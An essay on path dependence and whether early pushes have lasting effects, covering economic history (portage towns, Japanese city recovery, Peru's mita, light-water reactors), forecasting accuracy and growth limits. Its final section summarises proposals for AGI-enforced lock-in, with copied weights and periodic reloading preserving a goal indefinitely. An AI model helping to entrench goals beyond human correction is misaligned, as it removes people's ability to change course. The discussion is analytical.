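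During the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop at the fall line. The average county on the fall line still had 13.1 per cent of the water-transport jobs along its river in 1880, but only 2.6 per cent by 1930.

To measure what remained, Bleakley and Lin compared places within 15 miles of a point where a river crosses the fall line with other places in the same river basin. They included every major crossing, even those with no recorded trading town, so that they wouldn't count only the successes. In 2000, counties near a crossing were about two and a half times as densely populated as the comparison counties. In satellite images, places near a crossing were about 1.7 times as bright at night.

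Other details fit the explanation. Rivers that drain more land had more farmers upstream with goods to sell, and a 10 per cent larger area upstream goes with about 4 per cent more people per square mile at the crossing today. Bleakley and Lin found no clear effect where the area upstream was very small, or at imaginary portage sites further inland on the same rivers.

The portage towns' advantage grew after its cause had gone. From the period up to 1870 to the second half of the twentieth century, population density in portage counties rose by roughly another 58 per cent relative to the other counties. Most of this relative growth was over by about 1930, and since then portage towns have grown at much the same rate as other places of similar density. An 1844 business directory in Louisville, Kentucky, contained a complaint that a canal around the local falls served private interests at the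 public's expense, but the city kept growing.

Old buildings don't seem to explain this. Only a small share of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and that share is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin can't rule out some other large investment they didn't measure, but they think people mainly want to live and work near one another and care less about exactly where. The rapids determined where they gathered, much as the first few drivers might determine which side of the road everyone uses.

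An effect that lasted from 1850 to 2000 persisted through only about 3.6 doublings of the American population. A technology that doubles every two years goes through that many doublings in about seven years.

### Germany's air hub

An airport hub is tied to its location even more strongly than a town, because passengers can change planes easily only where many flights meet. In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) used the division of Germany to test whether a temporary event could permanently move a hub.

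Before the Second World War, Berlin had Germany's leading airport. After the war, East Germany surrounded West Berlin, only the Western Allies' airlines could fly there, and Frankfurt became the hub. Reunification in 1990 removed the original cause of the move, but Redding and colleagues found no sign that the hub was returning to Berlin. In 2024 Frankfurt's airport handled about 62 million passengers and Berlin's about 25 million, although Berlin has nearly five times as many inhabitants.

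Redding and colleagues conclude that Germany could support a hub in either city and that division moved it from one to the other. Frankfurt may instead have become the better site, since most of the country's people and businesses are in the west. The researchers argue against this explanation, but it is hard to be sure with only one hub to study. Division also kept Berlin out of the competition for four decades, a much larger intervention than most people who hope to influence a technology could manage.

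### Cities that grew back

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the bombing of Japan in the Second World War. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared devastated cities with those that had suffered little or no damage. If a city's size drifts up and down at random, a city that loses half its people should stay smaller than it would otherwise have been. But if something fixes its size, it should grow unusually fast until it has caught up.

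The cities that lost more people during the war grew faster after it, by almost exactly enough to cancel the loss, and the typical city returned to its former relative size within about fifteen years. Davis and Weinstein's follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), covered 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found that cities typically recovered even the specific industries they had before.

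They favour a combination of two theories, in which geography determines which regions have the most people and increasing returns help determine how large the differences are. On this view, natural advantages such as a sheltered harbour or flat land attract people again after the bombing, so even a huge temporary shock has no lasting effect.

But a recovery can also reflect the strength of earlier history. Suppose a city can settle at either 500,000 people or 100,000, and the tipping point between them is 200,000. If bombing reduces it from 500,000 to 250,000, it will grow back, and it will look as though it had only one stable size. If bombing reduces it to 150,000, it will shrink to 100,000 and stay there. A recovery therefore shows only that the shock did not push the city past any tipping point that may exist.

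Bombs also leave much of a city's history in place, because survivors still own their land and know their trades, and everyone remembers where the centre was. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that Hiroshima's destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years of the atomic bomb, and that the natural features the researchers could measure for each block don't explain why. One plausible reason is that people rebuilt there because they expected others to, though the site may also have some advantage that nobody measured.

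Bleakley and Lin suggest two reasons why their results differ from those in Japan. Bombing destroyed buildings but not natural advantages, whereas canals and railways removed a natural advantage and left the buildings standing. Japan's land also varies more, so good sites are scarcer there than on the flat American coastal plain, where many places would have done about equally well. As with Arthur's adopters, early events matter most when the alternatives are nearly equal.

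The recovery of the Japanese cities is evidence of lasting early influence only if history, rather than geography, brought them back. If geography did, neither the founders nor the bombers had much influence over city sizes, whereas if history did, the founders' influence was strong enough to withstand later shocks.

### Roman towns in Britain and France

One way to separate the effects of geography and history would be to erase a country's towns and see where people build new ones. The fall of the Western Roman Empire came close to doing this in Britain, where town life almost disappeared. In France, town life shrank but continued, perhaps partly because bishops stayed in the old Roman towns. Michaels and Rauch (2018), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, treat France as an indication of what might have happened in Britain if town life had not collapsed there.

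Sixteen of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, but only two or three of Britain's are. Roman towns had often suited armies and roads, but by the Middle Ages trade by water was more important. When British towns revived, people more often chose sites that ships could reach. By 1700, 87 per cent of Britain's townspeople lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56 per cent of France's. Michaels and Rauch found that towns without this access grew more slowly in both countries between 1200 and 1800, so many French towns seem to have been stuck in bad places for centuries.

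Two countries make a small sample, and Britain, as an island, has more coast to build on. But the extra coast can't be the whole explanation, because the Romans often chose inland sites on the same island.

France's population has probably grown about tenfold since Roman times, so the locations of its towns have lasted through a little over three doublings of population in some 1,800 years. The United States had roughly as many doublings in the 150 years after 1850. Britain's town locations departed from the Roman pattern only because its towns collapsed almost completely.

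### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a better example of deliberate influence than Richmond, whose founders weren't trying to influence where Americans would live in 2000. The US government set up the TVA in 1933 to develop one of the poorest parts of the country, with dams, cheap electricity and better transport.

Because comparing the Tennessee Valley with richer regions would be misleading, Kline and Moretti (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared it with areas for which politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. The Tennessee Valley Authority produced large gains in both farm and manufacturing employment. After the federal subsidies ended, the farm gains disappeared, but the manufacturing gains kept growing for a long time.

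Increasing returns can explain why the same programme, in the same place, had a lasting effect on factory jobs but not on farm jobs. A factory attracts suppliers and skilled workers, who make the area more attractive to the next factory. A farm does much less for its neighbours, so little kept subsidised farm jobs there once the subsidy ended.

The lasting effect looks smaller for the country as a whole. Kline and Moretti estimate that the TVA's direct investments raised national productivity enough to justify their cost. But the valley's further gains from factories being near one another were offset by losses in other regions, which would otherwise have benefited from those factories. Tennessee got lasting industry, but the self-reinforcing growth that followed the investments added almost nothing to national productivity.

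### When history decides and when it only delays

An early advantage that lasts two centuries might be permanent, which would make it path dependence in David's strict sense, or it might be fading very slowly. In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson (2020) worked out when each should happen, which depends on agglomeration, the tendency of people and firms to attract more people and firms.

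The following simplified version is ours. Two towns have equally good sites, but one is larger than the other by x per cent. Its size in each generation depends on how strongly its current residents attract others, A, and on how strongly the houses, roads and firms left by the previous generation do so, B:

x(now) = A × x(now) + B × x(before)

Rearranging gives x(now) = B/(1 − A) × x(before). If A is 0.3 and the larger town starts 10 per cent ahead, the lead changes as follows.

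| B | A + B | Lead after 5 generations | Lead after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 19% | 38% |

If A + B is less than 1, the lead shrinks, so history only slows the towns' return to equal size. If it is more than 1, the lead grows until something outside the formula, such as high rents, stops it, and history determines which town ends up larger.

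A must also be below 1. Otherwise the current residents would be enough to sustain a town by themselves, and either town could win if people expected it to, regardless of what the previous generation had left behind. *The Geography of Path Dependence* (2018), an earlier version of Allen and Donaldson's work, describes the result, in which each situation leads to only one next step, but the final outcome can still depend on the starting point.

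In Allen and Donaldson's full model, fitted to American data from 1800 to 2000, small temporary shocks had effects that lasted for centuries. Over much of the range of estimates consistent with the data, the effects were permanent and changed people's overall welfare as well as where they lived. In the rest of the range, the effects eventually faded. It is hard to distinguish a permanent effect from a slowly fading one with only two centuries of data.

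### Forced labour in Peru and technology in 1000 BC

From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced communities in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell (2010) studied whether this system, called the mita, still affects living standards by comparing districts just inside its boundary with districts just outside. Household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

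Dell argues that Spain kept large landowners out of the mita districts because they would have competed for the same workers. Elsewhere, large landowners secured roads that helped people get their crops to market. If she is right, the mita's forced labour affected later generations because the patterns of land ownership and roads it led to remained after it ended.

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong (2010) recorded which technologies, such as writing and metalworking, the predecessors of today's countries had in 1000 BC, around AD 1 and in 1500. Places that were ahead in one period tended to be ahead in the next, though the most robust result was the link between technology in 1500 and income today. They suggest that existing technology makes new technology cheaper to adopt, so an early lead persists even after the original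 tools are all obsolete.

If this is right, the lead would have outlasted the tools, empires and religions of 1000 BC. But the evidence comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

### Neighbours are not independent evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many such results because neighbouring places tend to be alike, so they are not independent evidence. If northern Italy is richer than the south and also had more of some medieval institution, a hundred towns from each region may look like two hundred pieces of evidence that the institution made places rich, when they may be closer to two.

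Kelly first described the problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), using 27 studies. *Understanding Persistence*, a follow-up on 25 studies, found that adding basic controls for broad geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the criticism further in a new paper with the same title as the first. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but each varied gradually from place to place, as real data do. Economists usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. That should happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but without a correction for similarity between neighbouring towns it happened 38 per cent of the time. A t-statistic above 4, which would normally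 look overwhelming, occurred 8 per cent of the time.

They then took one leading result from each of 30 published studies, including the two above. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| | Comin, Easterly and Gong: technology in 1000 BC | Dell: the mita |
|---|---|---|
| p-value in the original analysis | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| p-value with simple controls for location | 0.83 | 0.32 |

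Conley and Kelly also tested the result about 1000 BC by replacing the real historical data with random values with a similar geographical pattern. The random values appeared significant 37 per cent of the time.

Their full method removes broad geographic trends, then groups the data into a few large blocks, usually four, so that similar neighbours no longer count as separate evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. In two thirds of the studies, the effect was reversed in at least one block.

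Conley and Kelly say that they haven't disproved any particular study. They tested one analysis from each study, and the others might hold up. An insignificant result can also mean that the data are too weak to detect a real effect, and they conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

The controls are also open to reasonable objections. The simple test of the result about 1000 BC compares countries with others in the same part of the world. If ancient technology made all of western Europe richer than all of sub-Saharan Africa, this comparison would remove much of the effect it was meant to test. But without the control, we can't distinguish the effect of ancient technology from that of anything else that differs between the two regions. Dell's result about the mita is easier to defend, because she compared districts close to a boundary and had separate evidence about land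 and roads. It deserves more confidence than the result about 1000 BC, though less than its original p-value suggests.

None of the city studies was among the 30. Studies that follow the same places over time have some protection because they can subtract whatever is permanently different about each place. *Understanding Persistence* reports that correcting for similarity between neighbouring places tended to make the estimates in such studies more precise, but made estimates from one-off comparisons between places much less precise.

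Bleakley and Lin had already tried several corrections for the similarity of neighbouring places, including one that Conley devised in 1999, and reached broadly the same conclusions. They didn't use the newer method with a few large blocks, so their analysis is worth rerunning with it. Even so, it is hard to see how a gradual trend could put a town at nearly every place where a river crosses the fall line. The Mississippi is the most informative exception. It drains far more land than any of the other rivers, but it is too large to form rapids where it crosses the line, and there is no city there.

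## Whether the direction of an early push can be foreseen

Someone who wants to shape the distant future has to know which way to push. In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, looked for a safer alternative and found chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are barely toxic. Someone who cared about safety in 1930 would have had good reason to promote them. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A molecule of the main refrigerant stays in the air for about a century, so promoting it early would have had lasting effects, many of them harmful.

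Suppose an early push has a chance c of changing the outcome, the better outcome is worth V more than the worse one, and the planner picks the right direction with probability q. The expected gain is

c × V × (2q − 1)

If q, the probability that the planner pushes in the right direction, is 0.5, the average gain is zero however long the effect lasts, and the planner has still paid for the push. At a q of 0.6, the planner gets a fifth of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Below 0.5, the push does harm on average, and the harm grows the longer the effect lasts.

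### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British Royal Commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tar solved that problem, but hardly anyone at the time was thinking about carbon dioxide from exhaust pipes.

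Paul David reached a similar conclusion about technical standards in *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987). In a market like the one Arthur described, a small push can determine the winner only before one technology gets far ahead. David called government agencies in such a market "blind giants", because they have the most power over the outcome when they know least about how to use it. Once the market has settled, they know more but can do little for the people left with the losing standard, whom he called "angry orphans".

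Both versions describe a trade-off, and how bad it is depends on whether people learn quickly enough. The table uses made-up numbers. Its last column is the chance that a push improves the outcome minus the chance that it makes the outcome worse.

| Doublings of the key variable so far | Chance that a push changes the outcome | Chance of picking the right direction | Net chance of an improvement |
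|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 52% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15% | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 75% | 5% |
| 6 | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| 8 | 1% | 95% | 0.9% |

The best time to act in this example is after four doublings, when half of the original influence is gone. If people learned everything two doublings later than the table assumes, the best time would be after six, and the push would achieve only half as much. Collingridge's argument therefore doesn't show that nobody can ever steer a technology. But someone who acts as early as possible because influence is greatest then may be choosing nearly the worst moment.

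### The light-water reactor

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. They now make up more than four fifths of the world's power reactors, but in the early 1950s they were one of many candidates. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear research, also ran experimental reactors that used liquid sodium, organic liquids or heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron.

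The US Navy wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine, so its nuclear programme, under Hyman Rickover, developed a compact design that used water under high pressure. A prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the navy's design was further along than the others, and Westinghouse adapted it for the plant at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957.

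Britain and France began instead with reactors cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, and Canada used heavy water. These designs could run on natural uranium, whereas light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could already make in quantity because of its weapons programme. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

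According to Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, light water came to dominate largely because of its early adoption and heavy development, although people considered other technologies better. This fits Arthur's model, with a navy as the first adopter. Suppliers and operators learned from each light-water plant, which made the next one a safer purchase than a rival design that few people had built.

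In *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history for the US Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) offer evidence against part of this account. The AEC ran a demonstration programme from 1955 to see which designs were ready for commercial use, rather than simply handing the navy's reactor to the power companies. Light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable. Among the other designs, the sodium-graphite plant at Hallam in Nebraska closed after about two years, and the Fermi fast breeder reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown in 1966.

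But these trials were not equal. Of the 13 completed demonstration plants that Gillespie and colleagues list, eight used light water. The other five each used a different design, so every rival got a single attempt, against a technology on which the navy had already spent years. A rival could have lost because its design was bad or because it was new. Britain's experience is harder to reconcile with Cowan's argument. It kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades, but its second generation was late and expensive (Dungeness B took nearly twenty years to produce any power), and its last nuclear plant of the century used pressurised water. But Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well enough to stay in use. The navy's choice probably affected how thoroughly light water won, but it is less clear that the world ended up with the wrong reactor.

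American power companies learned what nuclear plants really cost much too late to help them choose. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant for a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Both firms lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but the low prices led other buyers to believe that nuclear power was cheap. By the time the first full-scale commercial light-water plants were running, power companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity. Every full-scale commercial plant that America completed in the twentieth century was ordered between 1963 and 1975. Gillespie and colleagues found that those completed after 1985 cost, on average, more than three times as much as those completed earlier.

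Fast growth makes this kind of mistake easy. If a plant takes six years to build and an industry's total orders double every year, they will reach 64 times their initial number before the industry has any experience of running the first plant, compared with only four times if they double every three years.

In 1953, the effects of a push towards light water were much harder to foresee for civilian power than for submarines. Rickover wanted a submarine engine and got an excellent one. But the safety of the early design depended on its small size, and civilian reactors soon grew. Shippingport produced 60 megawatts, while new reactors in the 1970s produced more than 1,000. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had helped to develop pressurised water for submarines, later explained that the building around a small reactor could be relied on to contain a melted core, but that engineers could not guarantee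 this for a large one. Opinions about whether it was good for nuclear power to spread so fast have also changed, as people came to worry about accidents and then about carbon dioxide.

### How far ahead costs are predictable

Some features of a technology are much easier to predict. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

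y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and K is the standard deviation of the noise. In the older approach, costs scatter around a fixed trend line, so a bad year doesn't affect later years. In a random walk, every surprise moves the starting point for all later years.

To forecast, we take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. After τ years, the variance of the error is

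K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year we extend it. At a horizon as long as the record, when τ equals m, the two contribute equally. (There is also a correction for having to estimate K, which matters mainly when m is small.)

To test this, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals, and made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the six years of data available up to its starting date. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Unexpected changes in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction for that.

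They then applied the corrected model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Thirty-three years of price changes gave a drift of −0.10, or a fall of about 10 per cent a year, and a K of 0.15. We used their formula to calculate the figures in the table.

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
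| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

For 2030, the top of the forecast range is more than fifty times the bottom, so the forecast is of little use for setting a budget. But the chance of getting the direction wrong falls as the horizon gets longer, because the expected fall in price adds up faster than the forecast errors. Someone in 2013 could be more confident that solar panels would be cheaper in 2030 than that they would be cheaper in 2018. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly ten cents a watt, well below the median forecast of 27 cents for that year but within the range.

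This confidence depends on having a long record. With the same drift and noise but only five years of data, the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 rises to roughly one in five. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data didn't show a clear improvement. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three. A buyer in 1963 had no cost record from full-scale plants to extrapolate from, and couldn't have known whether reactors would become cheaper, as transistors did, or more expensive.

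### Designs, uses and consequences

A planner can forecast the key variable well and still have most questions unanswered. Someone who knew in 2000 that solar panels would get cheaper could not have inferred from that which material they would be made from or which countries would make them. Uses are harder to foresee than costs, although people sometimes predict them correctly. In the 1965 article that led to Moore's law, Gordon Moore predicted how many components would fit on a chip and also mentioned home computers and portable communications equipment. Thomas Edison did worse with his own phonograph. In 1878 he published a list of ten uses for it, with dictation first and music fourth.

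It is harder still to predict whether a use will be good for people, because that depends on how many of them adopt it and what else has changed by then. The CFCs in one refrigerator do no detectable harm to the ozone layer. The damage came from use on a scale that nobody was considering in 1930. A planner therefore needs to be right about several things at once. If someone has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each of a technology's growth, its main use and the consequences of that use, the chance of being right about all three is 51 per cent.

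### The record of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts had been at horizons of at least ten years. His main finding was that we can learn little about this from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely to be scored, and they rarely said how confident they were. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check because the facts were hard to find. Usually there was also no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Somebody who predicts that 100 national borders will not move may score 98 per cent without knowing any geography, so we can't judge the score unless we know what a simple guess would have scored. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, planned to keep making long-range forecasts with numbers attached, so that it would eventually have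 a better record to learn from.

A few studies allow some comparison of how accurate technology forecasts have been. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before 2000. A panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, as were those made with quantitative rather than qualitative methods. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, but experts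 were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

The most encouraging results concern military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s for 2020, and called their accuracy "respectably high". Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about weapons' physical effects, which fits Albright's result. But Kott and Perconti did the scoring about two years before 2020, and they used forecasts from the open literature, where authors who expect to be wrong may prefer not to publish. They also warn that different groups assess accuracy in different ways, so their result is hard to compare with others.

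In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored 5-, 10- and 25-year political forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage. The researchers had picked things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a technology that doubles every two years is much harder to forecast.

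Given this evidence, Garfinkel's doubt about foreseeability seems reasonable but a little too sweeping. People can sometimes make accurate forecasts decades ahead, especially in computing and where they have long records. However, the forecasters in these studies predicted what would happen, not what difference a particular act would make or whether that difference would be welcome. A good score therefore gives a planner little assurance about the effects of an early push.

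### Choosing a curve

Forecasters with the same data can still disagree about which curve to draw through them. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine this in the debate over artificial general intelligence. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI development to have a profound effect on society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the two camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological growth will be exponential, steady or eventually flat.

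The third question has a long history. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the rate at which coal production was doubling. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More recently the inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that each technology grows fast and then plateaus, in an S-curve, but that new technologies replace old ones quickly enough to keep overall progress exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks competition and natural limits will flatten the overall curve too.

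Early data can't settle an argument like this. On the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, a technology grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and noise easily hides a difference that small. Yet the ceiling is then less than seven doublings away. Modis himself fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, though he offered the figure only as a rough idea. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising.

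They conclude that the answers to their three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". That seems too strong for the question about growth, since comparing Adams's and Modis's forecasts with what happened revealed their mistakes. But the evidence may arrive after the decisions it should have informed. Fisher and Severini add that believing in a transformation creates pressure to get there first. A forecast can then speed up commitments that would be wiser to make later, when people know more.

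### Acting without knowing the direction

Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and choosing technologies that would be easy to correct, so that people could find their mistakes early and change course. Paul David similarly thought governments should try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like.

Suppose two designs are equally likely to be the better one. The better one will be worth 100 and the worse one 40, so choosing now is worth 70 on average. Keeping both alive until the answer is clear costs 10, so waiting is worth 90. If the market might lock in at random during the wait, the advantage of waiting shrinks, but it disappears only when the chance of lock-in reaches two thirds. Delay is therefore worth paying for even when it will often fail. The AEC paid for several kinds of reactor, but after the failures in its second round of demonstration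 plants it concentrated mainly on light water.

Rules can also be easy to correct. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required regular scientific reviews, and let governments tighten the limits on substances already covered without negotiating a new treaty. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries. By then CFCs had been in use for more than sixty years, so this is also a case of late action that worked. It helped that, unlike with cars, only a few companies made CFCs, those companies could develop substitutes, and most people didn't care what was inside their refrigerators.

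In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when people should work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He points out that people working long before a problem arises don't yet know what form it will take, so they may waste their effort. This is a reason to leave direct work until later. But he thinks some work is better done early. This includes setting a course, since changing direction is easier at the start. It also includes building capacity, by learning skills or bringing in people who can work on the problem once they understand it.

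The forecasting evidence supports Ord's point about nearsightedness, but it counts against much of what he says about setting a course. A person who changes the course early needs to know which direction is better, and long-range forecasters have the most trouble predicting that. Setting a course early makes most sense when the course would be good however the technology develops. Keeping good records of accidents, for example, is likely to be useful whichever reactor design becomes dominant.

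Building capacity needs less foresight, because people can decide later how to use it. Someone still has to be around to make that decision, and Franklin's loan fund shows that money can outlast its owner's purpose. Capacity can also favour one design. Rickover's programme trained engineers and suppliers to build one kind of reactor, and their skills were a large part of what the civilian industry inherited. A group that wants to keep its options open would have to train people in several designs and keep funding those that seem to be losing.

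## Whether influence becomes permanent when growth ends

If an early choice could disappear with each doubling, it will almost certainly disappear after enough of them. But growth may eventually stop. If it does, a choice that has lasted until then will no longer face the risk from further doublings, and it might affect the rest of history.

### How many doublings are left

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, imagines the world economy growing by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

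In a follow-up on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the possibility that people could create more value without using more matter, for example by writing better novels. Another 1,200 years of growth would multiply the economy by 20 billion, which would require, for every atom in the galaxy, a person whose year was about 20 billion times better than a perfect one. He grants that this is conceivable. His argument is not a proof, but it makes endless growth at today's pace hard to believe in.

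Limits on energy are much closer. If energy use on Earth keeps growing about tenfold each century, waste heat will make the surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, or about 14 doublings, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*. Switching to cleaner energy wouldn't prevent this.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says he considers a limit thousands of years away because he tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would. A more practical reason is that the economy could start doubling faster. If advanced AI made it double every year, it would reach the limit set by the number of atoms within 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within about 20. Growth could also fade out, or a catastrophe could end it, long before the economy reached that limit.

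The table shows an early effect's chance of lasting through different amounts of remaining growth. A hundred doublings is a factor of about 10³⁰.

| Survival per doubling | 14 doublings | 100 doublings | 234 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 0.99 | 87% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 79% |

If growth ends after a hundred doublings and 90% of early choices survive each doubling, most are gone long before the end. With a survival rate of 99% per doubling, more than a third remain when growth ends.

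### The years after growth

An influence that fades with time rather than with growth will keep fading after growth ends. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of it ending in any given year must be below about one in 1.4 million.

The end of growth could also endanger an early choice in new ways. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change keeps altering which institutions and practices give an advantage, so few of them have time to take over everywhere. If change slows, competition could have time to spread the ones that do. The firm that gained 0.1 per cent a year by abandoning a safety practice, for example, needed about 4,600 years to match its 99 rivals. No industry today stays the same for that long, but one might if new technology stopped appearing.

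On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson advises targeting systems that haven't yet become rigid, which he compares to persuading children before they become stubborn adults. He remembers people giving this reason for working on Xanadu, an early hypertext project meant to influence the future web. The web that people use grew out of a different project, so Xanadu's supporters were early enough but picked the wrong system. Hanson adds that a world government might last a very long time and keep features from the people who shaped its beginnings. He thinks another revolution on the scale of farming or industry could come within a century or so, and that it may be worth saving resources for it.

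### How machines could preserve a goal

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how the yearly risk might become tiny. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains the mechanism with the example of a government that dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

1. The government builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
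2. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. The robots also stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. Working AGIs learn on the job, and their goals may drift. The government therefore reloads the original from time to time and uses it to check them.

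MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. Human institutions have to rely on documents, which always leave something out, and on officials who die and whose successors have other ideas.

Copies help enormously if they fail independently. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the government replaces failed copies at the end of the year as long as one survives. A single copy lasts 100 years on average, three copies last a million years, and five last ten billion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of a war or software fault that ruins every copy at once, the average can't be much more than 10,000 years, however many copies there are. (These rates are ours, for illustration.)

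Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, lists other causes of change that technology could remove, including ageing, new generations, natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what is going on. His most extreme example is a society of digital people (minds running on computers) in a virtual world that resets whenever some key feature changes.

The builders might still give the AGI a goal slightly different from the one they intended, and every copy and check would then preserve the mistake. The original AGI may also have to judge situations that nobody imagined during its training, and outsiders could attack. Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

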